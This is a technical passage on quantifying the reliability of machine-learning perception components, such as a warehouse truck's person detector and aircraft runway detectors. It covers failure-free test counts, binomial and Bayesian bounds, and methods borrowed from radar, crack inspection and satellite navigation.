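For p = 0.05, dividing −2.996 by −0.0513 gives 58.4, so the testers need 59 encounters. For 99 percent confidence, 0.01 replaces 0.05 in the first logarithm.

| Failure probability to rule out | Failure-free tests for 95 percent confidence | Failure-free tests for 99 percent confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 59 | 90 |
| 0.01 | 299 | 459 |
| 0.001 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
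| 0.0001 | 29,956 | 46,050 |

When the failure probability p is small, ln(1 − p) is about −p, so 95 percent confidence takes about 3/p tests. *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) gives rounded versions of these results for the bands of IEC 61508. Moving from 95 to 99 percent confidence takes only about half as many tests again, while showing a failure probability ten times lower takes ten times as many. A developer with a fixed number of tests can therefore go from 95 to 99 percent confidence by raising the claimed limit on the failure probability by about half. For example, 90 tests without a failure give 99 percent confidence that the miss rate is below 5 percent.

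For a function that runs continuously, testers count hours instead of encounters. To show with 95 percent confidence that a unit has fewer than one dangerous failure per billion hours, they need about 3 billion hours of operation without such a failure, which would take a single unit about 342,000 years.

The calculation behind 95 percent confidence starts from a detector with a given miss rate and works out how often that detector would pass. It does not give the chance that a detector that has passed is good. Ladkin and Littlewood describe 95 percent confidence as a better than 19-in-20 chance that the claim is true, which is common shorthand but does not follow from the calculation. Suppose a buyer tests 1,000 detectors, of which 990 miss 6 percent of people and ten miss one person in 1,000. About 26 of the poor detectors pass 59 tests by luck, along with nine of the good ones. Nearly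 three-quarters of the detectors that passed therefore miss more than 5 percent of people, even though each poor detector had less than a one-in-twenty chance of passing.

### When the detector misses somebody during the test

If the detector misses one person in the 59 encounters, the makers cannot claim the 5 percent bound. They could have planned a longer test that allows for a miss. A detector with a 5 percent miss rate has slightly less than a 5 percent chance of missing at most one person in 93 encounters, so 93 encounters with one miss support the same claim as 59 with none. With two misses, the claim requires 124 encounters. For a bound of one in 1,000, allowing one miss raises the requirement from 2,995 encounters to about 4,740.

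The general method, called an exact binomial bound, works backwards from the result. If testers saw k misses in n encounters, they look for the miss probability p at which k or fewer misses would happen just 5 percent of the time:

Σ C(n, i) · pⁱ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = 0.05, summed over i from 0 to k

Here C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose which i of the n encounters are the misses. With no misses, the sum reduces to (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, the formula above. For one miss in 59 encounters, the solution is p = 0.078, so the makers could claim a miss rate of at most 7.8 percent, although they observed only 1.7 percent. For the 200 misses in 10,000 images mentioned earlier, the upper bound is about 2.25 percent, close to the observed 2 percent. A common shortcut uses the bell curve instead of the binomial distribution. It works well for 200 misses and badly for very few. With no misses, it gives an upper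 limit of zero, even though 59 successes don't prove that the detector never misses.

Testers must choose the rule before they see the results. Suppose they plan 59 encounters, see one miss, and only then extend the test to 93. A detector that misses 5 percent of people then has two chances to pass, and it passes about 7.5 percent of the time.

If the makers retrain the detector to remove the cause of the miss, the count restarts from zero, because Littlewood's conservative advice about repaired programs also applies to the new weights.

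### The conditions behind the formula

The formula assumes independent tests. The truck's camera takes 2,995 images in five minutes, but if they all show the same worker standing at a packing table, they amount to little more than one test. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) lists several reasons why failures cluster. The inputs may drift into a region where the software fails and stay there for a while, an early failure may corrupt the software's memory, or conditions may become steadily harder. The makers should therefore count separate encounters, with different people at different times, instead of images.

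Ladkin and Littlewood also insist that the mix of inputs in the tests must be identical to the mix in future use, not just similar. In their example, a particular combination of inputs switches the software into a maintenance mode, in which it stops performing its critical function. An operating history without that combination may match the new application in every other respect and still fail to predict its failures. In another case, a developer assured the assessors that a program did not depend on satellite navigation signals, but it soon stopped working properly when they switched on a jammer.

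No warehouse will match the makers' test mix exactly, but the Fraunhofer group's worst-case formula gives an upper limit on how much a mismatch can raise the miss rate. If 1 percent of encounters in service are of a kind that the test never included, the miss rate rises by at most one percentage point. A bound of 5 percent would then become at most 6 percent, but a bound of one in 1,000 could be wrong by a factor of more than ten. A lower claimed rate therefore requires a test that matches the warehouse more closely.

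Ladkin and Littlewood require the testers to notice every failure. For the truck, this depends on the people who label the recordings. If they overlook one person in 200, the test can't show whether the detector missed them too, and these are probably the people in dark coats whom it does miss. Such a test can't support a bound of one in 1,000, however many encounters the makers add.

The tested program must also be the exact version on the truck. Ladkin and Littlewood add that it should be deterministic and keep no memory between tests. The frozen detector meets these conditions if it handles each image separately, and one that tracks people can meet them if it restarts before each test. (A planner that draws at random could also satisfy the arithmetic if its draws were independent between tests.)

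Finally, the makers must not use the test set to choose or improve the detector. Suppose they train 20 detectors, each of which misses 5 percent of people, give each one its own 59 tests and release one that passes. If the results are independent, there is a 63 percent chance that at least one passes. Retraining on the missed encounters and repeating the same test is even worse, because the detector can memorize those encounters.

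### Where testing runs out

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, considered an observer who knows nothing about a program except that it has run for t₀ hours without failing. They calculated the chance that it will run for another t hours as

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without failure, the program has an even chance of surviving another 1,000 and a one in ten chance of surviving another 9,000. To have an even chance of surviving a billion more hours, it must already have run for a billion without failure. That is a third of the 3 billion hours calculated above, because an even chance of survival is a different and weaker requirement than a bound at 95 percent confidence, but neither test is feasible.

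Requirements this strict have a practical purpose. Littlewood and Strigini cite a calculation that, at 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per hour, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a one-in-ten chance of at least one such failure in 30 years. They argue that even if engineers built software this good, nobody could know it until the product had been in use for a very long time, and that better statistical methods would not help because there is too little evidence.

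Butler and Finelli, two NASA researchers, reached a similar conclusion for flight systems the same year in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered a target of one failure in a billion ten-hour flights, or an average of 10¹⁰ hours between failures. Waiting for a single failure would take about 1.14 million years with one unit and 114 years with 10,000 units. They also checked whether engineers could save time by extrapolating from the improvement seen during debugging. For one experimental program, the extrapolation predicted that engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the target, and that finding the last one alone would take about 340,000 years.

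Testing can be feasible for systems that receive few inputs. In Butler and Finelli's formula, the test time is proportional to the number of inputs the system receives per hour of use and to the time needed to test each one. A flight-control computer that reads its sensors ten times a second would need over a million years of testing. A system that receives one input a day would need 1.3 years if testers could check each answer in a tenth of a second. Butler and Finelli warn that each input usually takes longer to test in slow systems, since someone also has to establish whether the answer was right. Still, the formula explains why engineers can test a reactor's emergency shutdown with tens of thousands of simulated demands but can't do the equivalent for an aircraft's controls.

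The truck lies between these cases. A computer can replay recorded encounters faster than they happened, but the makers first have to record and label them. If a warehouse provides 200 independent encounters a day, collecting the 29,956 needed for a bound of one in 10,000 takes about five months. A bound of one in a million would take 41 years. Recording in many warehouses would shorten this, provided that the mix of encounters still matched what each truck will face. Testing alone can therefore support modest claims for the detector, of perhaps one miss in 10,000 encounters. Similarly, 1991 draft guidelines for the British nuclear industry, cited by Littlewood and Strigini, did not allow anyone to assume a probability of failure on demand below 10⁻⁴ for safety-critical software.

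### Is 95 percent accuracy comparable with one failure in a billion?

The National Academies contrast ImageNet's 5 percent error with failure rates below 10⁻⁹ and conclude that statistical learning alone can't close the gap. (They write the stricter figure as 99.99999999 percent, which corresponds to 10⁻¹⁰.) The gap is real, but the two numbers have different units. An ImageNet error is one wrong label for one image, and it may only be a confusion between two breeds of dog. The safety figure is a rate of dangerous failures per hour. It is also at the edge of the strictest band in IEC 61508, and the truck may need a much less strict target.

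Dividing 5 percent by 10⁻⁹ per hour gives a factor of 50 million, but this factor is meaningless without an assumption about how image errors lead to accidents. At ten images a second, an hour contains 36,000 images. If every wrong image were a dangerous failure, a limit of 10⁻⁹ per hour would allow about 3 × 10⁻¹⁴ errors per image, and the factor would grow to nearly 2 trillion.

Suppose the truck hits a worker only if it misses him in 20 successive images, over two seconds. If the 20 errors were independent, the chance would be 0.05²⁰, or about 10⁻²⁶ per encounter, far below the limits in safety standards. If whatever hides him in the first image, such as a dark coat, also hides him in the other 19, the chance stays at 0.05. Converting the error rate per image into a rate per hour therefore depends mainly on how strongly errors persist from one image to the next, which the 5 percent figure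 doesn't measure.

The National Academies' practical conclusion holds despite this objection. Errors from a fixed function tend to persist as long as the scene does, so relying on the optimistic calculation is unsafe, and no feasible test could confirm that errors are independent at such low rates. The Academies recommend designing systems on the assumption that perception will be substantially uncertain, which is sound advice whether the true factor is a thousand or a trillion.

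### Adding what engineers knew before the test

The buyer with 1,000 detectors needed to know the mix of good and bad ones before testing to work out how many of the successful ones were good. Bayesian methods make this starting information explicit. The assessor starts with a prior distribution, which gives how plausible each failure probability seems before the test. The assessor then multiplies each plausibility by the chance that a component with that failure probability would have produced the test results, and rescales the products so that they add up to one. The rescaled products show how plausible each failure probability is after the test.

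The result depends on the prior, and for extreme claims on little else. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, an observer who wants to conclude after only 1,000 hours of testing that a system has an even chance of running a million hours without failure essentially has to believe that before testing starts.

Few assessors can justify a complete prior. Conservative Bayesian inference, which Bishop and colleagues introduced in 2011, asks them for only one or two statements that they can defend. In the basic version that Salako and Zhao review, the assessor states a confidence θ that the failure probability is no higher than an engineering goal ε, which is stricter than the required bound b. The method then searches all the priors that fit this statement for the one that gives the least favourable answer. If the component meets the goal, the worst case is that it only just does. If it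 misses the goal, the worst case is a failure probability slightly above b, where the component is unacceptable but has the best chance of passing the tests. After n tests without failure, the assessor's confidence that the component meets the bound is therefore at least

θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − b)ⁿ]

For the truck, let the bound be one miss in 1,000 encounters and the goal one in 10,000.

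| Confidence before testing that the detector meets the goal | Failure-free encounters needed for 95 percent confidence in the bound |
|---|---|
| 90 percent | 830 |
| 50 percent | 3,270 |
| 10 percent | 5,710 |

An assessor who starts out 90 percent sure that the detector meets the bound needs nearly three-quarters fewer tests than the 2,995 in the standard calculation. One who starts out 50 percent sure needs more than 2,995. Unlike the standard calculation, this one gives a probability that the detector meets the bound, which is what most people think 95 percent confidence means.

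The saving is justified only as far as the evidence supports the 90 percent. For conventional software, that evidence might be a long record of use elsewhere, a detailed analysis of the code or the quality of the development process. A learned detector has little code to analyse, so its makers need other evidence. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) estimates a classifier's probability of misclassifying a random input by combining the operational profile with checks of how often the classifier changes its answer when an input changes slightly. The paper suggests that such results could supply the prior for a Bayesian assessment of the whole system.

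An assessor can't choose a single pessimistic prior and use it for every claim, because the worst prior depends on the claim. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, derive the worst prior for the chance that software will handle its next m demands without failure. With their formula, an assessor who is 90 percent confident in the goal of one in 10,000, and has seen 3,000 encounters without a miss, can claim at least an 89 percent chance of no miss in the next 1,000. The most damaging miss probability for this claim is about one in 2,500, compared with one in 1,000 for the bound in the table. A much worse detector would probably have missed somebody already, and a better one would be less likely to miss somebody in the next 1,000 encounters.

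These calculations still assume independent tests. Salako and Zhao allow for doubt about this and find that if an assessor starts below a certain level of confidence, a long run of successes eventually reduces confidence in the system. As a simplified example, suppose the assessor is 99 percent sure that the detector misses one person in 10,000, independently each time. The assessor gives the remaining 1 percent to the possibility that the detector is faultless except during the annual stocktake, when it misses everyone sitting on the floor. The tests take place in ordinary weeks. The first kind of detector has a 37 percent chance of getting through 10,000 encounters without a miss, while the second kind always does. After 10,000 successes, the probability of the second kind has risen from 1 to 2.7 percent, and after 50,000 it has reached 60 percent. A few scattered misses would have ruled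 out the second kind, which is why, in some of Salako and Zhao's scenarios, an assessor gains more confidence from a test with some failures than from a perfect one.

Bayesian reasoning can also combine a modest reliability claim for a complex component with a claim that a simple one is probably free of faults. The chapter *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture* describes a system with two channels. The complex channel does the normal work, and the other only has to bring the system to a safe state, so it may be simple enough for engineers to argue that it contains no faults. In the chapter's example, tests show that the complex channel fails on about one demand in 1,000, and the assessor judges that the simple one has a one-in-1,000 chance of being imperfect. Multiplying the two gives one in a million, or 10⁻⁶. The chapter then adds 10⁻⁵ for causes that defeat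 both channels, such as a misunderstood requirement, for a total of about 1.1 × 10⁻⁵. Nearly all of that total comes from the shared causes, which the assessor has to estimate by judgement. For the truck, the simple channel could be the laser scanner but hardly the neural network.

### A convention and a hazard analysis

The 95 percent level is usually traced to the British statistician Ronald Fisher. In a 1925 handbook for researchers, he found it convenient to call a result significant if chance alone would produce it less than one time in twenty. A year later he suggested one in fifty or one in a hundred for readers who wanted a stricter threshold. Fisher worked in agricultural research, where a repeated experiment could correct a mistake, and his reasoning did not concern how many people a machine may injure. Ladkin and Littlewood use 95 and 99 percent in their tables because these levels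 are typical, but say in a footnote that they do not endorse either in general.

The tolerable failure rate has to come from a hazard analysis, which starts with the harm and works back to the component. Suppose that each truck has 5,000 encounters a year in which it would hit somebody if it did not brake. With 95 percent reliability, it would hit 250 people a year. If the warehouse tolerates one collision per truck in 100 years, the protective function may fail in at most one of 500,000 encounters. A fleet of 1,000 trucks would still have ten collisions a year at that rate, so the warehouse owner and the manufacturer may want different targets. Showing a rate of one in 500,000 by testing would take about 1.5 million encounters without a failure, far more than the makers can collect. They would need to slow the truck down near people, keep walkers out of some aisles or add another protective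 device, and then repeat the analysis to see how reliable the detector still has to be.

Dong and colleagues describe a systematic way to do this for robots with learned components. A team first asks what could happen if each of the system's functions deviated from its purpose. It then draws a fault tree, a diagram that traces an accident back to combinations of component failures, and uses it to divide the tolerable rate among the components. They propose, as one principle for setting that rate, that the new system should be at least as safe overall as the conventional machine or human worker it replaces.

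The target for Sizewell B's protection system was originally one failure in 10,000 demands, but it was later relaxed to one in 1,000. According to Littlewood, the evidence included a very large computer-aided analysis of the code, though the analysis could not handle some of the more complex parts. Engineers had also tested the system intensively, but the tests were not statistically representative of real demands, so nobody could calculate a failure probability from them. The experts agreed that this evidence supported a claim of only one in 1,000. The assessors then re-examined the safety case for the whole plant, which also had a much simpler hard-wired backup, and found that one in 1,000 was enough.

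## How should a component's error rate be measured if it is treated like a sensor?

A hazard analysis sets a limit on how often the truck's detector may miss a person, but it doesn't include a way to check whether the detector meets that limit. Engineers have long faced the same problem with other instruments. Every radar misses some aircraft and every ultrasonic probe misses some cracks, but people rely on both because someone has measured how often they miss and in what conditions.

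Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues (2024), in *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II*, extend this practice to learned components. The report comes from a joint project of EASA and Daedalean, a Swiss company that develops neural-network avionics. They treat a trained model as a sensor that approximates a function too complicated to program. They consider the comparison apt because any guarantee about either one is probabilistic. The readings are right on average, but any single reading may be wrong.

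### Detections and false alarms in radar

A radar receiver picks up noise as well as echoes, so its designers set a threshold, and the receiver reports a target whenever the received power exceeds it. If the threshold is T times the average noise power, noise alone exceeds it with probability e^(−T). For a target whose echo fluctuates and is on average S times as strong as the noise, one of Peter Swerling's standard models gives a detection probability of e^(−T/(1+S)).

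| Threshold T | False alarms | Detection of a strong echo (S = 100) | Detection of a weak echo (S = 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.2 | 1 in 10,000 readings | 91% | 43% |
| 13.8 | 1 in a million readings | 87% | 28% |

A radar that takes a million readings a second would raise about 100 false alarms a second with the lower threshold and one with the higher. A detection rate therefore means little without the false-alarm rate at the same threshold. Engineers plot the two rates against each other for all thresholds to get a curve called the receiver operating characteristic, a name that comes from radar.

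The formula also applies at distances nobody has tested. Echo power falls with the fourth power of distance, so the weak echo in the table could come from the same aircraft 1.8 times further away.

### The crack size found 90 percent of the time

Inspectors look for cracks in aircraft parts with ultrasound, eddy currents or dye. A US Department of Defense handbook, MIL-HDBK-1823A (2009), is the reference document for measuring how well they find them. Its central quantity, written a90/95, is the crack size that a procedure finds at least 90 percent of the time, with 95 percent confidence.

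The simplest demonstration uses 29 cracks of one size. A procedure that finds only 90 percent of such cracks would find all 29 with a probability of 0.9²⁹, or 0.047, so 29 finds in 29 trials support the claim that a procedure finds more than 90 percent. But good procedures often fail this test. One that finds 95 percent of the cracks passes only 23 percent of the time, and one that finds 99 percent passes 75 percent of the time.

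The handbook's main method uses cracks of many sizes and fits a curve to the results. It recommends at least 60 flaws if the inspection returns only "hit" or "miss", and at least 40 if it returns a signal strength. A common curve for hits and misses is

POD(a) = 1 / (1 + (a/a₅₀)^(−b))

where POD is the probability of detection, a is the crack size, a₅₀ is the size found half the time and b sets how steeply the curve rises. The curve lets cracks of different sizes support one another as evidence, which is why 60 flaws can cover a whole range of sizes. This is legitimate because a larger crack normally returns a stronger signal.

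Inspectors fix the detection rate at 90% and the confidence level at 95%, then find the smallest flaw size at which the procedure meets both, instead of measuring the detection rate at a given size. The truck's makers could likewise report the distance within which the detector finds a stated share of people.

### Undetected errors in satellite navigation

For a Category I landing approach using satellite navigation, the International Civil Aviation Organization's Annex 10 requires the horizontal position to be within 16 metres of the true position 95 percent of the time. It separately limits the integrity risk, which is the chance that the error exceeds 40 metres without a warning within six seconds, to 2 × 10⁻⁷ per approach.

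If position errors followed a bell curve in two dimensions, a system that just met the 16-metre requirement would exceed 40 metres about 7 times in a billion, well within the limit. The integrity requirement therefore mostly covers faults that the bell curve leaves out, such as a satellite whose clock has drifted, and a 95 percent accuracy figure contains almost no information about those faults.

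Receivers look for such faults using spare measurements. A receiver has four unknowns, its three position coordinates and its own clock error, so it needs four satellites. With a fifth, it can check whether all five distances fit a single position. If they do not, it warns the pilot. This method is called receiver autonomous integrity monitoring (RAIM).

### The same measurements for the truck

The truck's makers have a threshold too, the confidence score of 0.5 above which the truck brakes. Their test would need images with people and images of empty aisles, and a rate for each (illustrative figures, as always for the truck):

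| Threshold | Miss rate | False-alarm rate | False alarms per hour of empty aisle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 3.5% | 0.002% | 0.7 |
| 0.5 | 2.0% | 0.01% | 3.6 |
| 0.3 | 1.2% | 0.08% | 29 |

The last column follows from the 36,000 images an hour. At a threshold of 0.3, the truck would stop unnecessarily every two minutes, and warehouse staff would soon ask for a higher threshold. The miss rate from the safety test would then no longer apply. The makers therefore have to choose the threshold before the final test, report both error rates at that threshold, and lock it. Average precision, the usual figure in detection benchmarks, is unsuitable here because it summarises performance over all thresholds and the truck runs at one.

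The overall miss rate can also hide a great deal. Suppose the makers record 3,000 encounters and sort them by conditions they listed beforehand.

| Condition | Encounters | Missed | Miss rate | Upper bound at 95 percent confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-lit aisle | 2,400 | 12 | 0.5% | 0.8% |
| Dim aisle, light clothing | 500 | 20 | 4% | 5.8% |
| Dim aisle, dark clothing | 100 | 28 | 28% | 36% |
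| All | 3,000 | 60 | 2% | 2.5% |

The detector meets a 2.5 percent target on average but misses more than a quarter of the people in the last group. Cima and colleagues want this kind of breakdown because the usual guarantees for learned models concern the average over the whole operational domain, which can hide a weak region. A safety case should give the worst row at least as much prominence as the bottom row.

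Cima and colleagues separate conditions in the world, such as location and the distribution of targets, from properties of the image. They list three image properties that a computer can calculate for every frame: average brightness, contrast (the spread of the pixel values) and entropy, which indicates how much texture the image contains. They warn that brightening a dark image does not make it equivalent to a bright one, because the dark image may have captured less information. A makers' table should therefore sort its rows by the brightness the camera recorded before any correction.

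Each added factor multiplies the number of rows. Five distances, four light levels, four kinds of clothing and four postures make 320 combinations. A 1 percent bound would take 299 encounters without a miss for each combination, or 95,680 in all. More rows also make it more likely that some bound is wrong by chance. If 20 rows each have a 95 percent bound and the results are independent, the chance that at least one bound is too low can be as high as 64 percent. Raising the confidence for each row to 99.75 percent reduces this to about 5 percent.

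A curve would reduce the number of tests needed, as it does for cracks. Suppose the detector finds half of all people who appear 20 pixels tall and b is 5. The formula gives 90 percent at 31 pixels and 22 percent at half that height, which is the same person at twice the distance. But the formula is only valid if people who appear larger are always easier to detect. When a worker stands a metre from the truck, only their legs may be in view, and a detector trained mostly on whole bodies could do worse there than at four metres. The makers would have to check the shape of the curve with tests at every distance that matters before using it to estimate rates they hadn't measured.

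#### Reference labels and independent data

A crack test has an unusually good reference because inspectors can cut the specimen open afterwards, or use specimens with flaws made to a known size. For the truck, the reference is the labels an annotator gives to the same images the detector sees. Cima and colleagues note that such labels are themselves noisy measurements, since annotators who repeat the task give slightly different answers.

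Annotation errors can make the measured miss rate too high or too low. If annotators mark 50 hanging coats as people in a set that also has 10,000 real people, and the detector correctly ignores the coats, the test counts 250 misses instead of 200. The more dangerous case is the one already described, in which annotators overlook the same people as the detector. The makers can reduce this risk by taking the reference from a source other than the images, such as position tags worn by test walkers.

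The test data must also come from outside the development team, as a buyer would demand of the specimens for any sensor's test.

There is not yet an equivalent for learned components of MIL-HDBK-1823A, the handbook for measuring how reliably nondestructive inspection finds flaws. In aviation, *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) notes that EASA has set objectives for developers but that no regulatory guidelines exist on the tools and methods for meeting them.

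### A runway detector for landing

One of the more complete published examples is a runway detector from Xwing, which was developing autonomous cargo aircraft. Durand, Dubois and Moss (2023), in *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems*, describe a network that finds the four corners of a runway in a camera image, and conventional software that calculates the aircraft's position from those corners. In their hazard analysis, they class a missed runway as a major failure, less severe than hazardous or catastrophic, and allow it a probability of 10⁻⁴ per approach.

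They collected 35,997 images, of which 5,000 were synthetic. Their test set, called the certification set, has 3,488 real images from nine flights. A separate team keeps it hidden from the developers. No landing sequence contributes images to both the training set and the certification set, because successive frames of one landing are nearly identical and a network could do well on the test frames by memorizing the training frames. When the certification team finds a failure, it may tell the developers what kind of situation caused it, but it does not share the image.

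They also train the detector on every runway where the aircraft is meant to land and call this "healthy" overfitting. The measured error rate therefore holds for those runways and is little evidence of the rate on others. Similarly, an inspection procedure qualified on one alloy and one part shape needs a new test for another.

Nine flights are too few to support a bound of 10⁻⁴. If each flight had one approach and the detector made no mistakes, the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate per approach would be 28 percent. Durand and colleagues therefore estimate the failure probability with simulated images. They describe each approach image by the distance to the runway and the angle of descent, and assign each value a likelihood. An algorithm called Bayesian safety validation runs the detector on one combination of values and uses the result to choose the next, concentrating on the boundary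 between success and failure. This produces a map of where the detector fails that takes little computation. The failure probability is the share of the operational profile that falls in the failing region.

They deliberately stopped the algorithm after 33 tries to illustrate what a developer does when the result is too high. The result was 5.8 × 10⁻³, 58 times the target, and is not the error rate of a product. One remedy is to narrow the operational domain by switching the detector on only within two nautical miles of the runway, where it meets the target. Another is to improve the model in the region where it fails.

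The first remedy implies that nearly all the failures lie beyond two miles. The assumed likelihoods put about 18 percent of the images there, so the detector would have to fail on about 3.3 percent of those images. However, the likelihoods were chosen to follow half of a bell curve that is highest at the runway. An aircraft that approaches at constant speed from four miles out spends half its time beyond two miles. With that profile and the same 3.3 percent, the overall failure rate would be about 1.7 percent, nearly three times as high.

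The units also differ, because the estimate is the chance of failure at one randomly chosen point of an approach and the requirement is per approach. As with the truck's error rate per image, converting one into the other requires an assumption about how long a failure lasts.

Most of the evidence comes from simulation, so the result is only as good as the simulated images. Durand and colleagues ask for flight tests at the points the algorithm selects, to check both the simulator and the boundary the algorithm found, which seems to be the right use of scarce flights.

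### An integrity check for runway corners

*Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (Valentin, Katz and colleagues, 2025), by Stanford researchers and an Airbus engineer, applies the navigation method almost unchanged. Its network also predicts runway corners, and it outputs a standard deviation with each predicted coordinate. Four corners give eight coordinates, and the aircraft's pose has six unknowns, three for position and three for orientation, so two coordinates are spare, much like the fifth satellite.

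The check works as follows:

- The software finds the pose that best fits the predicted corners, giving less weight to corners with a large stated uncertainty.
- It calculates where the corners of the known runway would appear from that pose.
- It measures the remaining disagreement, divides it by the stated uncertainties, squares the results and adds them up.

If the errors follow bell curves of the stated width, the sum exceeds s with probability e^(−s/2), so a threshold of 13.8 would reject one sound prediction in a thousand. A predicted corner that is far out of place usually raises the sum well above that. (The algorithm printed in the paper rejects predictions whose probability density is high, which would discard the best fits, presumably a slip.)

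Valentin and colleagues add the check because the network's uncertainty estimates are reliable only on images like those it trained on. On other images, it may report low uncertainty and still be wrong. The check is more valuable than any uncertainty estimate from the network because it uses the runway's geometry, which is known independently of the network.

But the check can miss errors that all four corners share. If low sun shifts every predicted corner five pixels to the left, the corners still look like a runway seen from an aircraft that points in a slightly different direction. The software finds that pose, the disagreement is nearly zero, and the check passes. Satellite receivers have the same weakness when several satellites err together, but shared errors are much more likely in a network because it calculates all four corners from one image with shared weights, while satellites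 have separate clocks. Valentin and colleagues justify the bell curve by treating camera noise, lighting and the model's approximation error as independent sources that add up. The approximation error is fixed for any given image, so it need not average out over an approach. Still, their results on a public set of runway images agree well with the stated uncertainties.

The truck could use a similar check on its false alarms. Because the floor is flat and the camera's height is known, the software can work out the distance to an object from the bottom edge of its box. A box that implies a person 40 centimetres tall probably surrounds a parcel, but it could surround a small part of a person, so the software should be slow to discard it. The check doesn't work for misses. A pilot knows that the runway is there, so a missing prediction is itself a warning. Nobody knows in advance whether a person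 is in the aisle, so an empty output looks the same whether it is right or wrong.

### Use frequency combined with local tests

Ordinary test sets have another weakness, which is that they check each image once and say nothing about its neighbours. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation and* *Operational Profiles*, combine the two kinds of evidence. They divide the possible inputs into small cells and calculate

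λ = Σᵢ Opᵢ · λᵢ

This is the earlier sum for the failure probability, calculated cell by cell. Opᵢ is the share of use that falls in cell i, and λᵢ is the share of inputs in that cell that the model gets wrong. A cell that receives 0.2 percent of use and has a local error of 10 percent adds 0.02 percentage points to the failure probability.

Each cell must be small enough that only one answer is right within it. Earlier work on image collections found that pictures of different classes lie a minimum distance apart, several times the size of the changes that robustness studies usually make, and Zhao and colleagues choose cells that fit within that distance. They estimate each cell's share of use by placing a small bump of probability on every recorded input and adding up the bumps. They estimate its local error by drawing random inputs from the cell and running the model on them.

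Their smallest example uses points in a square divided into 250 by 250 cells. For images, which have vastly more cells, they compress each image to 8 or 16 numbers, estimate how often each cell of that smaller space occurs in use, and test only the most frequent cells.

| Data | Error on the ordinary test set | Estimated error with use frequency and local tests |
|---|---|---|
| Points in a square | 1.8% | 0.49% |
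| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 2.35% | 3.65% |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 8.5% | 23.4% |

For the points, the estimate is below the test error because the model was robust almost everywhere except near the boundary between the classes. For the photographs, it is nearly three times the test error because many correctly classified pictures have close neighbours that the model gets wrong.

There is no confidence bound for the images. Zhao and colleagues give an upper bound of 0.4899 percent for the points, barely above the estimate. Their formula adds 1.96 standard deviations, and the variance they list (0.000004) would put the bound near 0.88 percent, so either the variance column holds standard deviations or the bound is too low.

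Two of the method's assumptions matter more. The method treats all inputs within a cell as equally likely, which amounts to adding random noise to the pixels. Images from real warehouses vary in other ways, such as shadows, blur and different coats, so the 23.4 percent is a forecast for photographs in use only if the noise resembles what the camera will add. Where a cell contains no labelled example, the method treats the model's majority answer as correct. If the truck's detector consistently missed people in dark coats and no labelled example came from that region, the method would record no errors there. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that this is a strong assumption when a model has very bad regions, and suggest paying people to label those regions once there is a way to detect them.

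Computing time is another limit. At the reported running times, testing the 170,000 cells for the digits one after another takes about 20 hours, and testing the 23,000 cells for the photographs takes about 43 hours.

In the longer version of the method, Dong and colleagues choose the cells at random. This yields a bound for images too, though the bound does not account for error in the use frequencies or the local tests. They tried the method on a simulated underwater vehicle that inspects pipes and cables, and on a wheeled robot that reads five kinds of traffic sign. They also trained each model a second time on deliberately disturbed images to make it less sensitive to small changes. This lowered the estimated error for the digits, the photographs and the underwater vehicle. For the sign reader, it risked raising the estimated error because the detector's mean average precision fell from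 0.98 to about 0.81, even though the retrained detector would have looked better on robustness alone.

### Where the comparison breaks down

The international guide to measurement uncertainty, which Cima and colleagues use, begins with repeating the measurement and looking at the spread. A frozen detector gives the same answer each time it receives the same input, so the spread is zero even if the answer is wrong. Cima and colleagues list substitutes, such as treating successive video frames as repeated measurements, adding noise to the input or asking several different models. These vary something other than the detector's own error, so the spread may still be small where the detector is consistently wrong.

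Filters that combine readings over time, such as the Kalman filter, are designed for errors that average zero, have a known spread and are independent of one another. Cima and colleagues distinguish failures at isolated points from failures in regions with too little training data. At an isolated point, changing a single pixel may be enough to correct the output, and the next frame is no more likely to fail than any other. In a region with too little training data, the next frame will probably fail too, so averaging does not help. How such runs of errors affect the truck depends on the rest of the system.

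Real sensors make systematic errors too. A radar can show a ghost aircraft in the same place every time because of a reflection from a hangar, and a hostile transmitter can deliberately deceive a satellite receiver. But physical laws let engineers predict how a sensor will behave in conditions they did not test. The hangar's position determines where its reflection appears, and a crack between two tested sizes will return a signal between theirs. Engineers have no such law for a network. The small network worked out by hand earlier found a person at an outline value of 0.8 and missed one at 0.82.

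No physical law limits what a network responds to. Daedalean's aircraft detector once reported a traffic cone as a helicopter. The developers had trained it on pictures of a helicopter model whose rotor rests on a roughly cone-shaped part. Testing how detection varies with distance or light would not have found this error, because nobody would have thought to include traffic cones in the test conditions. In a well-known story that may be folklore, a tank detector had learned only to distinguish the time of day at which the photographs were taken.

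In response to the tank story, Cima and colleagues recommend checking that the data cover every combination of the cue and the truth. The truck's makers would need images of people with and without reflective vests, and of vests hanging on racks. If the detector has learned to detect vests instead of people, it will miss people without vests and stop the truck for the racks. This check works for cues that somebody suspects. To find other cues, developers can use methods that show which parts of an image influenced the output, or that generate images to which the network responds strongly. Cima and colleagues compare this to hypothesis testing, where developers collect evidence until they can reject the hypothesis that the model uses its data wrongly. They also warn developers against seeing only what they expect.

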